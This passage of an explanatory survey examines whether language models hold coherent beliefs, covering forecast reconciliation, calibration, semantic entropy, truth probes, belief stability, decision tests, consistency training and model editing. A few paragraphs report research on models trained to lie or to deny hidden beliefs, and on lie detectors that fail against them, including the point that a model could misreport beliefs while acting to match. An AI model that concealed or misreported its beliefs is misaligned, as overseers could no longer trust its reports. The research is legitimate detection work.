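| Move to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Have an untrained language model reconcile them | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average ten runs of the forecaster | −6.6% | −42% |
| Have a specially trained model reconcile them | −9.3% | −86% |

Two of the methods removed every violation, but one of them made the forecasts less accurate. Averaging ten runs improved accuracy more than either of those two methods, though it left more than half of the inconsistency in place.

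The accuracy theorem guarantees that moving to the nearest consistent forecasts reduces the total error on all the related questions. The Brier scores in the table cover only the original questions, so the gain there can be small. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who thinks a candidate has a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%. The nearest consistent forecast is 0.45 for both. If the right probabilities were 0.40 and 0.30, the correction would reduce the total error but make the first forecast, which was right, worse.

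The best results came from the specially trained model, which read the forecaster's reasoning on all the related questions before adjusting the probabilities. Its training rewarded accuracy as well as consistency, so its 9.3% gain cannot be attributed to consistency alone. When Yuan and colleagues removed the written reasoning, the gain fell to 2.7%, about the same as from moving to the nearest consistent forecasts. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from combining evidence that the forecaster had gathered separately for each question. An inconsistency is useful here because it shows that two forecasts rest on different evidence, but someone still has to work out which evidence is better.

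### Whether better calibration brings coherence

Recalibrating a model's forecasts can make them less coherent. A common method, Platt scaling, adjusts every forecast with the same curve, which researchers fit to past results. If past forecasts were too high, the curve lowers new ones, including both the forecast for rain and the forecast for no rain. A curve that turns 0.6 into 0.5 by shifting the odds would turn 0.4 into about 0.31, so two forecasts that added to 1 would then add to 0.81. Yuan and colleagues found that Platt scaling increased the violations of sums by 28%. But it also made the Brier score slightly worse, so their result is only weak evidence about what a successful recalibration would do.

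Matta and colleagues claim more broadly in their summary that common ways of reducing calibration error leave violations of the probability rules unchanged, but their detailed results are more mixed. One of their tests uses the product rule, under which a model's confidence on a two-step question should equal its confidence on the first step times its confidence on the second step, given the right answer to the first. If it is 80% sure which city is the capital of Norway and 90% sure who designed the opera house in Oslo, it should be 72% sure who designed the opera house in Norway's capital.

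Telling a small Llama model to think step by step reduced its calibration error by 22% and its violations of the product rule by 41%, but hardly changed its sensitivity to rewording. When Matta and colleagues compared a larger Llama model with a version trained further on human ratings, the further-trained version had a slightly lower calibration error but violated the product rule 15% more. These comparisons used only 200 questions per task. Li and colleagues cite the study for the weaker claim that reducing calibration error *can* leave incoherence unchanged, and these results fit that claim.

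Incoherence can help correct overconfidence. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) proposes asking a model to generate rival answers and state its confidence in those too. In simplified form, if the model gives 0.9 to its own answer and to each of two rivals, dividing 0.9 by the total of 2.7 gives an adjusted confidence of 0.33. A model that gives high confidence to three incompatible answers probably can't identify the right one, and the lower number reflects this.

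### Agreement as a sign of confidence

One can estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question many times and seeing how often the answers agree, rather than by asking how confident it is. *Self-consistency sampling*, which Wang and colleagues introduced for reasoning problems, takes the most common answer, and the share of answers that agree with it can serve as a measure of confidence. This assumes that made-up answers vary more from sample to sample than answers the model has learned.

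Answers can differ in wording and mean the same thing, so Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar developed *semantic entropy*, which groups answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are. In a simple version:

semantic entropy = − the sum, over all groups, of *p* × log *p*

Here *p* is the share of answers in a group. The result is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing, and it rises as their meanings vary more. Suppose a model is asked for Norway's capital ten times. Eight answers mean Oslo, in four wordings used twice each, and two say "Bergen". Treating each wording as a separate answer gives five groups and an entropy of 1.61, while grouping the answers by meaning gives two groups and an entropy of 0.50. Another language model usually does the grouping, and it can make mistakes.

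Agreement often separates right answers from wrong ones better than the model's written confidence does. Matta and colleagues took pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, that a Qwen reasoning model had given to short factual questions. The right answer had the higher agreement in about 83% of pairs, but the higher written confidence in only 56%, barely better than chance. Agreement was less accurate for six other models, at 56% to 74%.

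Matta and colleagues acknowledge that using agreement to measure belief assumes that how often a model gives an answer matches how confident it is in that answer. But a sensible person who is 60% sure that it will rain, and has to name the more likely outcome, will say "rain" every time rather than 60% of the time. Agreement also depends on the temperature setting, since at zero even an unsure model should give almost the same answer every time.

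A more serious problem is that a model can make the same mistake every time. Asking again averages out random errors, but it doesn't correct a false claim that the model learned from its training text. In Wu and colleagues' study, for example, models got some exam questions wrong in the same way every time. If a model answers 100 questions identically every time and 10 of the answers are wrong, checking whether its answers agree can't identify those 10.

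### Beliefs that a model repeats perfectly

A model that gives the same correct answer every time may still change it easily. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found 995 questions that a Qwen model answered correctly in 30 out of 30 attempts. Misleading material in the prompt reduced its accuracy on these questions to 33.8%. For example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until it was told that others thought the answer was Jacob Palis.

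Xu and colleagues suggest that a firmly held fact is one the model can connect to related facts. They wrote an average of about eight "neighbour" questions for each of 2,000 facts and calculated a score for *neighbourhood consistency*:

score = *p* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₘ)^(1/*m*)

Here *p* is how often the model answers the main question correctly, and *p*₁ to *p*ₘ are how often it answers each of the *m* neighbour questions correctly. If it always gets the main question right and gets three neighbours right 90%, 80% and 10% of the time, its score is about 0.42. If it got each neighbour right 90% of the time, the score would be 0.9. Ordinary self-consistency on the main question would be perfect in both cases.

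They then took facts that a model had answered perfectly, and compared the 35% with the highest neighbourhood scores and the 35% with the lowest. After the four models saw misleading discussion among other AI agents, accuracy fell by 11% to 19% on the high-scoring facts and by 23% to 29% on the low-scoring ones, depending on the model. These losses are much smaller than in the test of 995 questions, so how fragile a belief looks depends heavily on the misleading material. Asking a model to reconsider its answer usually reduced the loss, but having it reason step by step sometimes increased it.

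Changing one's mind when several others disagree can be reasonable. The models could not detect that the experimenters had arranged for the others to be wrong, and a coherent thinker who considered the others fairly reliable would also have become less sure. The test measures how firmly a model holds its beliefs, which is desirable only when those beliefs are true.

The neighbourhood score also counts correct answers, so a tester can calculate it only for facts she already knows. Without an answer key, she could still check whether the neighbouring answers fit together, but a false belief would pass that check as easily as a true one if the beliefs around it were false and fit with it.

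## Whether a model has one set of beliefs: evidence from its internals and its choices

A language model that contradicts itself may have one inconsistent set of beliefs, several sets that it uses in different chats, or no beliefs on the subject. We cannot tell which from its answers alone, so researchers have also examined the calculations inside models and the decisions they make.

### Searching for a consistent feature

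A model represents each token of text as a list of numbers, called activations, which it recalculates at each layer. A *probe* is a small separate program that uses these activations to estimate something, such as whether a statement the model has just processed is true. Most probes are trained on statements that people have labelled true or false.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), relies on the fact that a claim and its negation cannot both be true:

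1. Write out many yes-or-no questions twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with the answer "No".
2. Give both versions to the model and record its activations at the last token.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the probe cannot simply detect which word came last.
4. Search for a direction in the activations, meaning a weighted sum of the numbers, that turns each version into a probability of being true and makes the following loss as small as possible.

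loss = the average, over all questions, of { [*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + [the smaller of *p*(yes) and *p*(no)]² }

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. Without the second term, a probe could get a perfect score by outputting 0.5 every time. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.6 give a loss of 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40, 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01.

On ten collections of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after a correction for favouring one answer over the other, and a probe trained with labels was right 83.7% of the time. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This did not affect most models, but it lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS still got 83.8% right from the same model's activations.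 Those activations evidently contained information about the right answers that UnifiedQA's own answers did not reflect.

CCS cannot show that a model's beliefs are consistent, though, because it looks for something consistent and ignores everything else in the activations.

### Other features that pass the same test

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested CCS on Meta's LLaMA 30b with simple pairs such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Their probes had a loss close to zero but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. The lowest possible score is 50%, because CCS does not establish which end of its scale means "true", and testers choose whichever gives the better result. At one layer, the probe gave an average of 0.99 to statements without a "not" and 0.01 to statements with one. It had learned to detect negation,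 which satisfies both terms of the loss regardless of which statement is true.

Hiding the "not" better might fix this failure, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that the problem is more general. The probability that a statement is true and commonly believed, and the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, also add up to 1. A probe could therefore detect "true and commonly believed" instead of "true", and CCS could not distinguish the two.

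Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that a probe can achieve a perfect loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. For example, a probe could give 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version of every question with an even number of letters, and do the reverse for all other questions. The two numbers always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is zero.

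The proof shows only that such probes are possible, so Farquhar and colleagues also checked what CCS finds in practice. They randomly added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" to film reviews. The probes predicted Alice's opinion but did badly at predicting whether the review itself was positive. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains such failures by noting that CCS removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, but the next most prominent one may not be truth.

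The Alice experiment is relevant to whether a model has several sets of beliefs. To predict text well, a model has to keep track of what different people think, and each person's opinions may be fairly consistent. A probe that finds a consistent set of opinions may therefore have found a character's rather than the model's. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight probes on 8,916 answers from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes no longer flagged the falsehoods. The models may in some sense have taken on the characters' beliefs, or the probes may just have been poor.

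### Four standards for a belief

Since consistency alone does not identify beliefs, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: the representation is mostly right about things the model should know.
- *Coherence*: it gives compatible results for a claim, its negation, its rewordings, and combinations of claims.
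- *Uniformity*: it works in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- *Use*: the model relies on it to decide what to write.

Hofweber and colleagues ask whether a state is *supposed* to be true, whereas these standards ask only how it behaves.

A probe's accuracy is not enough to show that it detects what a model believes, because many other properties correlate with truth in any set of test questions. In Levinstein and Herrmann's tests, probes trained with labels correctly classified 81% to 83% of scientific statements but only 37% to 41% of negated ones, which is worse than chance.

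They require use because a probe can extract information from a model that the model itself does not use. The same can happen with people. If a man is always wrong about whether stocks will rise, his niece can make excellent forecasts by reversing his predictions. The information in her forecasts comes entirely from him, but the forecasts are not his beliefs, because he buys stocks according to his own predictions.

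Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by changing its activations. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a rainy day. If researchers shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and it recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that representation. Herrmann and Levinstein warn that such tests are hard to carry out in general, because a model's behaviour also depends on its aims. For example, better information would help both an honest model and a deceptive one, but they would use it to write different things.

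Uniformity bears most directly on whether a model has one set of beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction for truth can differ even between positive and negated statements about cities. However, a model could store its beliefs in several ways without contradicting itself, just as someone can keep addresses in a notebook and appointments on a phone.

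If a model must be coherent to have beliefs, as Davidson held of people, a severely inconsistent model would count as having no beliefs. Researchers who probe a model could therefore find only mild inconsistencies among its beliefs.

### How well one belief survives alongside others

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) uses probes to study how a model's beliefs depend on each other. In its example, a model is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. This makes its belief about Oslo more fragile than its belief about Paris.

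They build on the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's view that a belief should remain probable when the believer supposes anything else that she doesn't disbelieve. Leitgeb's condition is all or nothing, so they turn it into a fraction, which they call *graded belief stability*:

stability of *P* = (the number of statements *x* for which Pr(*P* | *x*) > *t*) ÷ (the number of statements *x*)

Each *x* is another statement in the test that the model does not disbelieve. Pr(*P* | *x*) is the probability of *P* given *x*, and *t* is the threshold for belief. If there are 200 such statements, and the probability of the model's belief about Oslo stays above the threshold for 176 of them, the stability of that belief is 0.88.

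To estimate this, Dies and colleagues used a probe from Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025). The probe gives each statement a probability of being true, false or neither. The "neither" examples are about invented things, such as the city of Norminsk. A statement counts as a belief if "true" gets the highest probability. The threshold *t* is the lowest probability of "true" among the model's beliefs.

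To estimate the conditional probability, they gave the model the sentence "Given *x*, *P*" and used another probe to estimate the probability that the whole sentence was true. They had trained this probe on sentences labelled neither true nor false when *x* was false, and otherwise given the same label as *P* (true, false or neither).

The study tested 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Beliefs about the locations of cities were the most stable, with a typical score of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for definitions of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. The strength of a belief alone explained less than half of the variation in stability.

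They then checked whether stability predicts behaviour. They paired beliefs that a model held about equally strongly but that differed in stability, asked the model whether each was true, and challenged its answer three times, as a disagreeing user might. After each challenge, they measured how much the probability of its original answer had changed. On average, it changed more for the less stable beliefs in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject.

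The effect was small, typically 1 to 3 percentage points depending on the subject. It was clearly above zero in only 11 of the 36 combinations and clearly below zero in one. The measure counts movement in either direction, so a model that became *more* confident when challenged would look less steady.

It is also unclear whether stability measures how beliefs fit together, because most of the statements in the test are unrelated to each other. Learning that Surat is in India should not affect the belief that Oslo is in Norway. If a model's belief about Oslo drops below the threshold, an irrelevant sentence probably disturbed the model or the probe. In that case, low stability is closer to the sensitivity that Wu and colleagues measured by adding irrelevant sentences to questions than to a conflict between beliefs.

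Dies and colleagues also tested whether the probabilities from their probes were coherent. At most 0.21% of the pairs of statements were exactly coherent, but the typical pair needed changes of only about 1.5 to 6 percentage points per probability to become so. They treat the probabilities as estimates of how far a model's activations support a claim, and do not assume that the model has exact credences.

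### Whether stated probabilities explain decisions

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents two tests of whether a model acts on the probabilities it states, neither of which requires knowing the model's preferences. Unknown preferences make choices hard to interpret. If someone says that rain is 90% likely and leaves her umbrella at home, she may not believe what she said, or she may not mind getting wet.

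The study gave descriptions of patients to DeepSeek's R1, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, and two versions of GPT-5, one set to reason at length and the other very little. The four medical tasks covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and crying in children, with 200 patients in each. In one session, the model gave the probability that a patient had the condition. In another, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out, or declined to decide.

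One test checks whether a model's stated probability includes all the information about the patient's condition that its decision reflects. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a probability of 0.3, and 30 of them are ill. It diagnoses the condition in 40 patients, 24 of whom are ill, and rules it out in the other 60, 6 of whom are ill. The decisions distinguish ill patients from healthy ones much better than the stated probability, which is the same for all 100. All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test to some degree. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 15% on average for Llama, and by about 5% to 6% for the other three models.

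The other test checks whether the model's decisions follow its stated probabilities. As the probability of illness rises, the model should more often choose actions that suit an ill patient. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly passed. Six showed no clear increase, including all four for diabetes, and for fever, Llama chose such actions less often as the probability rose.

The failures in the first test do not show that the models were hiding what they believed. A model may judge the same patient slightly differently in each session, and two varying judgments are more informative than one. The decision could therefore add information to the stated belief even if the model always stated its current belief honestly.

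Yamin and colleagues also checked the law of total probability, the rule that Potash tested, by asking for a patient's risk with and without one additional fact. The models were usually much less coherent than a simple statistical program trained on the true figures, and those that did well on the decision tests were not reliably more coherent. This makes sense, because a model could consistently act on its 0.6 for rain when deciding about umbrellas and on its 0.6 for no rain when deciding about picnics, even though the two add up to more than 1.

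### Whether one belief can predict many answers

Smolin and Wilder (Wilder also worked on the previous study) treat every answer as an imperfect reading of a hidden degree of belief. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: which patients to screen for kidney disease, which player in a game of Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. For every case they collected three statements of probability and thirteen decisions. They assumed that a belief *z* affects each decision in a simple way:

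log-odds of taking the action = *a* + *b* × log-odds of *z*

The numbers *a* and *b* can differ between questions, but *b* must be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. Without a restriction like this, a single hidden number could encode almost any pattern of behaviour.

They inferred *z*, a hidden number for each case, from a model's stated probabilities and used it to predict the model's decisions. They also inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the stated probabilities. For the most capable models, the predictions put two cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for less capable models. Adding a second hidden number for each case did not noticeably improve the predictions. It should have helped if a model stated one belief and acted on another, so this is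 some evidence against such a split.

The study suggests that contradictory behaviour can also come from how a decision is described. Smolin and Wilder described the same decision in three ways. They told the model to act if the probability was above one third, that missing a real case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or that acting was a bet that would win two points or lose one. If only points matter, all three should lead to the same choice. Weaker models often needed a stronger belief before they would bet. Such a model might give an event a 40% chance and still refuse the bet, even though it is worth taking at any probability above one third. The model may have one belief about the event but apply different rules for acting on it. This effect was almost absent in the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra.

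A model's belief can still change from one attempt to the next. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case five separate times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a single case came from which piece of reasoning the model had written. So a model that gives a probability of 0.6 in one chat and 0.3 in another may have reasoned its way to a different belief in each. This resembles fragmentation, except that nobody could predict which belief the model would reach before it had reasoned.

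In the two studies of choices, Yamin and colleagues found that stated probabilities never captured everything behind a model's decisions, while Smolin and Wilder found that in the best models, a single stated probability gave more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. These findings are compatible, because a summary can be very good without being complete. Both studies also found that the stated probabilities of stronger models were closer to their decisions. This trend is harder to reconcile with Dies and colleagues, who found no consistent link between stability and a model's size. However, size is only a rough guide to capability, and a model can act consistently on a belief that is easy to change.

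Neither study of choices shows that a model has one consistent set of beliefs. Smolin and Wilder ask sixteen questions about each case, all concerning the same unknown fact, such as whether a certain player is the werewolf. A model could therefore pass their test while giving each of three players a 60% chance of being the only werewolf, even though those chances add up to 180%.

### What internals and choices add to questioning

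Simply asking a model whether its statements are truthful is quite informative. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that models judging the truthfulness of their own statements rated a true statement above a lie about 82% of the time, even though some had been trained to lie. The best technique Anthropic tried, which also worked by asking a model, raised this to 88%.

Observing a model's choices shows whether the probabilities it states are connected to what it does, which comparing its answers cannot show. But Yamin and colleagues point out that a sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport its beliefs and still pass their tests by making its decisions fit its false reports. A simple formula that calculated a patient's risk from age and blood pressure could also pass, though few people would say that it had beliefs.

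Looking inside a model could in principle settle both of these cases, but the tools are not yet good enough. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that they would deny, and tested four lie detectors on them. The detectors that relied on activations or token probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that were only instructed to lie. Only the detector that read the model's written reasoning still worked well, and it had an advantage because Cooney had used that reasoning to confirm the hidden beliefs.

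The evidence so far suggests that the most capable models act much as if they have a single degree of belief about each question, at least within one chat. It is still unclear whether their beliefs about different questions form one set. A more direct test would take a model that contradicts itself, for example by giving both rain and no rain a probability of 0.6, and change the activations behind one of the answers. If the other answer changed to match, the two would probably have a common source, but if it stayed at 0.6, the model probably calculated them separately.

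## Experiments that make models more consistent

Researchers have tested whether greater consistency makes a model more accurate by correcting its answers after it gives them and by penalising inconsistency during training. They have also changed single facts in a model to see whether its other beliefs change to match.

### Correcting answers from outside the model

In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) added a memory to Macaw, a question-answering model, without changing the model itself. They asked Macaw yes-or-no questions about 85 animals and plants, and stored each answer with Macaw's confidence in it. They also wrote 2,612 weighted rules, such as "if X is a dog, then X has a tail". A program called a solver then flipped some of the answers, searching for the set with the lowest total penalty. Each broken rule and each flipped answer added to the penalty.

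For example, Macaw believed that a pine is a plant, a tree and a vertebrate. Suppose its confidence in these was 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, and that two rules, "trees are plants" and "no plant is a vertebrate", each have a weight of 1:

| What the solver could do | Total penalty |
|---|---|
| Keep all three answers | 1.0 |
| Give up "vertebrate" | 0.6 |
| Give up "plant" | 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.9 |
| Give up "plant" and "tree" | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 |

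The cheapest choice is to give up "vertebrate", which is what the solver did in the experiment.

Correction raised the share of applicable rules that Macaw's answers satisfied from 72.5% to 96%. Accuracy rose from 69.3 to 85.8 out of 100, measured by F1 score, which penalises both rejecting true statements and accepting false ones. But the solver also introduced mistakes, such as reversing Macaw's correct answer that a rat is not a cat. It did so because several weak rules, such as those about catching mice and having a tail, together outweighed a strong one.

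The gain in accuracy can't be credited to consistency alone, because the rules contained human knowledge, some of which Macaw evidently lacked. Kassner and colleagues also labelled some facts by hand and used the rules to work out the correct answers to other questions, so answers that obeyed the rules were more likely to count as correct.

Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, replaced the handwritten rules with a second language model. Their program, ConCoRD, collects several possible answers to each question, and the second model estimates which of them contradict or imply one another. ConCoRD then looks for the combination with the highest score. In simplified form:

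score = the product of the odds of the chosen answers × (1 − *r*) for each relation they break

Here *r* is the second model's confidence that the relation holds. In one of the paper's examples, a model's most probable answer is "Tbilisi" for both the capital of Georgia and the capital of Afghanistan. Suppose it gives Tbilisi a probability of 0.9 for Georgia, and gives Tbilisi 0.6 and Kabul 0.4 for Afghanistan. The odds are 9, 1.5 and 0.67. If *r* is 0.9 for the relation that Tbilisi can't be the capital of both, answering "Tbilisi" twice scores 9 × 1.5 × 0.1 = 1.35. Changing the Afghan answer to Kabul scores 9 × 0.67, or about 6, so ConCoRD makes that change.

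Mitchell and colleagues tested ConCoRD on the animal and plant questions, and compared it with a solver that used the handwritten rules:

| | Accuracy (F1) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 83.1 | 83.5% |
| With ConCoRD | 91.4 | 92.0% |
| With the handwritten rules | 86.2 | 93.4% |

Macaw's starting scores differ from those in the BeliefBank study, so the two studies' final scores are not comparable. The handwritten rules produced the most consistent answers, but ConCoRD's answers were more accurate. Strictly enforcing a rule can introduce an error when the model is right about the premise but wrong about what follows from it, because the solver may reject the premise instead of the conclusion.

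A program can also leave contradictions in place and stop them from spreading. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, a 2025 paper, connects a language model to a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply every statement. In a test on the safety of medicines, the program found 92 contradictions that corresponded to medically significant errors, such as the conclusion that opioids are not addictive. It could still reason about other medicines, and the contradictions showed where the errors were.

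### Training a model to obey rules

A solver has to run every time someone uses the model. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, instead trained the model itself to obey rules. They used a penalty called the semantic loss, which *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) introduced for neural networks in general:

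loss = −log(the probability that the model's answers obey the rule)

The calculation treats the answers as independent. Suppose the rule is "if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal", and the model gives a probability of 0.9 to "a daffodil is a flower" and 0.5 to "a daffodil is mortal". The answers break the rule only if the first is yes and the second is no, which has a probability of 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.45. They satisfy it with a probability of 0.55, so the loss is 0.60.

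Raising "mortal" to 0.9 would reduce the loss to 0.09, but lowering "flower" to 0.1 would reduce it further, to 0.05. The model could therefore satisfy the rule by answering that daffodils are not flowers. Calanzone and colleagues can prevent this by combining the rule with the known fact that a daffodil is a flower, which makes "yes" to both claims the only acceptable answer. As with BeliefBank, the model then receives correct information as well as pressure to be consistent.

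The semantic loss also rewards certainty more than coherence. Suppose the rule is that exactly one of "rain" and "no rain" is true. Coherent probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 satisfy it with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Incoherent probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 satisfy it with a higher probability, 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. This hardly matters for questions with settled answers, such as whether an albatross is a bird, but it would be a bad way to train a model to forecast the weather, where the right answer is often uncertain.

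Calanzone and colleagues report that their models outperformed external solvers, and that the improvement extended to kinds of rules and sets of facts the models weren't trained on. They expect that if a model learns that albatrosses can fly because they are birds, it will infer the same about cockerels, which it represents as similar. However, a model that relied on similarity alone could also wrongly infer that penguins can fly.

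An earlier version of the study, *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), found that the method did better than ordinary training on facts when the model saw only 5% to 10% of them. With 75%, ordinary training did about as well on the facts that the rules implied, because the model could learn many of them directly.

### Changing one belief and checking the others

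Developers sometimes use *model editing* to correct a single fact in a model without retraining it. They usually adjust the model's internal numbers until it gives a new answer to one prompt. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) argues that this amounts to revising a belief, so other beliefs should change too. For example, if a model learns that someone studied architecture, it should become more confident that she is an architect.

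When one of a model's beliefs is edited, it is often unclear which others should change. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it could conclude that both are American, both are Canadian, or both come from somewhere else. The right conclusion depends on what the model already believes and how reliable the new information is, but an edit usually doesn't include the information's source. If the model imitates many authors, it is also unclear whose belief the edit changes.

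To get a definite standard, Hase and colleagues invented a world with about 100,000 facts, based on the Wikidata database, in which a person's place of education affects her likely occupation. They trained a small language model on sentences about this world. They also built a statistical program that counted the same sentences, revised its probabilities by Bayes' rule, and used the law of total probability to calculate the probability of an occupation.

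Suppose an edit makes it 95% likely that Grace attended a certain university, where 60% of graduates become politicians, compared with 10% elsewhere. The probability that she is a politician should then be 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.58.

In one test, Hase and colleagues changed a model's belief about where Grace Stone Coates studied to San Salvador University. That edit should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but it did not. The model also failed to accept the statement that the new fact "is true".

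When an edit should have changed a related answer, the edited model gave the new fact correctly 100% of the time but gave the correct related answer only 1% of the time. Its probabilities for the related facts differed from the Bayesian ones by an average of 59 percentage points, up from 34 before the edit. The edits rightly left facts about other people almost unchanged.

This is weak evidence about today's models. The model had only 83 million parameters, and its probabilities for claims and their negations were already incoherent before editing. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better. The model may also have memorised each person's occupation without learning that it depended on her education. If so, there is no reason to expect that editing her education would change the occupation the model predicts. Hase and colleagues point out that ordinary training teaches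 a model to predict a fixed collection of text and never requires it to revise a belief when the world changes.

### Training a model against a bettor

In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) directly penalises a model for incoherent probabilities. The work is a September preprint by a single author with no stated affiliation, and no outside experts have reviewed it. Dragonevskiy wrote down his criteria for success before each experiment, but kept them in his own files rather than in a public registry.

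He proposes that a model understands a set of words to the extent that nobody can make a Dutch book against the claims it makes with them. A model understands the words to degree (*k*, *ε*) if no bettor who combines at most *k* related claims can guarantee a profit above *ε* per unit staked. With *k* = 2, the bettor can compare a claim with its negation, or compare the model's answers to one claim in two formats. With *k* = 3, he can also test whether the model's answers to "A is higher than B", "B is higher than C" and "A is higher than C" are consistent. Limiting the bettor makes the standard possible to check, much as limiting the traders does in logical induction.

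Dragonevskiy argues that training a model only to predict text can make it fail this standard, however large the model is. Suppose that one author always affirms a claim and another always denies it, and they write equally often. The first writes 80% of the formal texts, and the second writes 80% of the casual ones. A perfect predictor of this text will give the claim a probability of 0.8 after a formal question and 0.2 after a casual one. A bettor can buy half a ticket for 0.1 using the casual question and sell half a ticket for 0.4 using the formal one. The tickets cancel out, so he keeps 0.3 whether or not the claim is true. (The preprint gives a profit twice as large, which requires a whole ticket on each side and exceeds its own limit on the total stake.)

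Style is evidence of who wrote a text, so the predictor is not wrong about the text when it uses style. Dragonevskiy accepts this and says the problem is using a text predictor to answer questions. A user's casual writing is not evidence against the claim. His argument covers only training on text prediction, though, and chatbots receive further training that could reduce the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) argues more loosely that such training rewards text that fits together locally rather than conclusions that follow logically.

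Dragonevskiy then measured four small models, planning to abandon the project if their typical sure loss was below 0.05. All four were below that threshold, with medians between 0.000 and 0.024. He continued because he saw larger conflicts between answers to the same questions in different formats. When he asked Qwen2.5 models questions in both Russian (yes or no) and English (true or false), a bettor could make an average of 0.15 against the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.06 against the 7-billion-parameter one. Since he found this only after looking at the results, he set new criteria before the training experiments.

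In the control runs, he trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on true answers to factual questions. In the other runs, he added a penalty equal to the profit that a bettor could guarantee by betting on a claim and its negation, or across two formats. On new questions, the median guaranteed profit for negation was 0.003 with the penalty and 0.331 without it.

But two of the four penalised runs became more coherent and less accurate, doing no better than chance on questions that required a chain of comparisons. Dragonevskiy found that runs collapsed in two ways. A model could give every claim a probability of 0.5, which is coherent but uninformative, or it could give extreme probabilities that were consistent with each other but had little relation to whether the claims were true.

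He therefore added a calibration term, the squared error on claims whose truth was known. With it, eight of ten runs met his standard for stability:

| | Control | With the penalty and calibration term |
|---|---|---|
| Sure loss for negation (median) | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Guaranteed profit across formats (mean) | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Factual questions right | 83.2% | 84.8% |

The calibration term may not explain the whole result, because Dragonevskiy also began saving the best version of each model during training, judged partly by accuracy. When he used the calibration term without the betting penalty, conflicts between formats did not fall, so the penalty was necessary for that improvement.

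Some of the coherence carried over to relations left out of training. The sure loss on chains of three comparisons, such as the "higher than" example, fell from 0.0036 before any training to 0.0015. But in the first experiment, claims joined by "and" were no more coherent than in the original model. In a different model, Phi-3.5, the improvement partly carried over to a new way of wording negation.

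### Whether resistance to Dutch books is understanding

Dragonevskiy's definition draws on the philosophical view that a word's meaning lies in the inferences it allows. Someone who thinks A can be higher than B while B is higher than A has not understood "higher". Betting tests can detect that kind of mistake.

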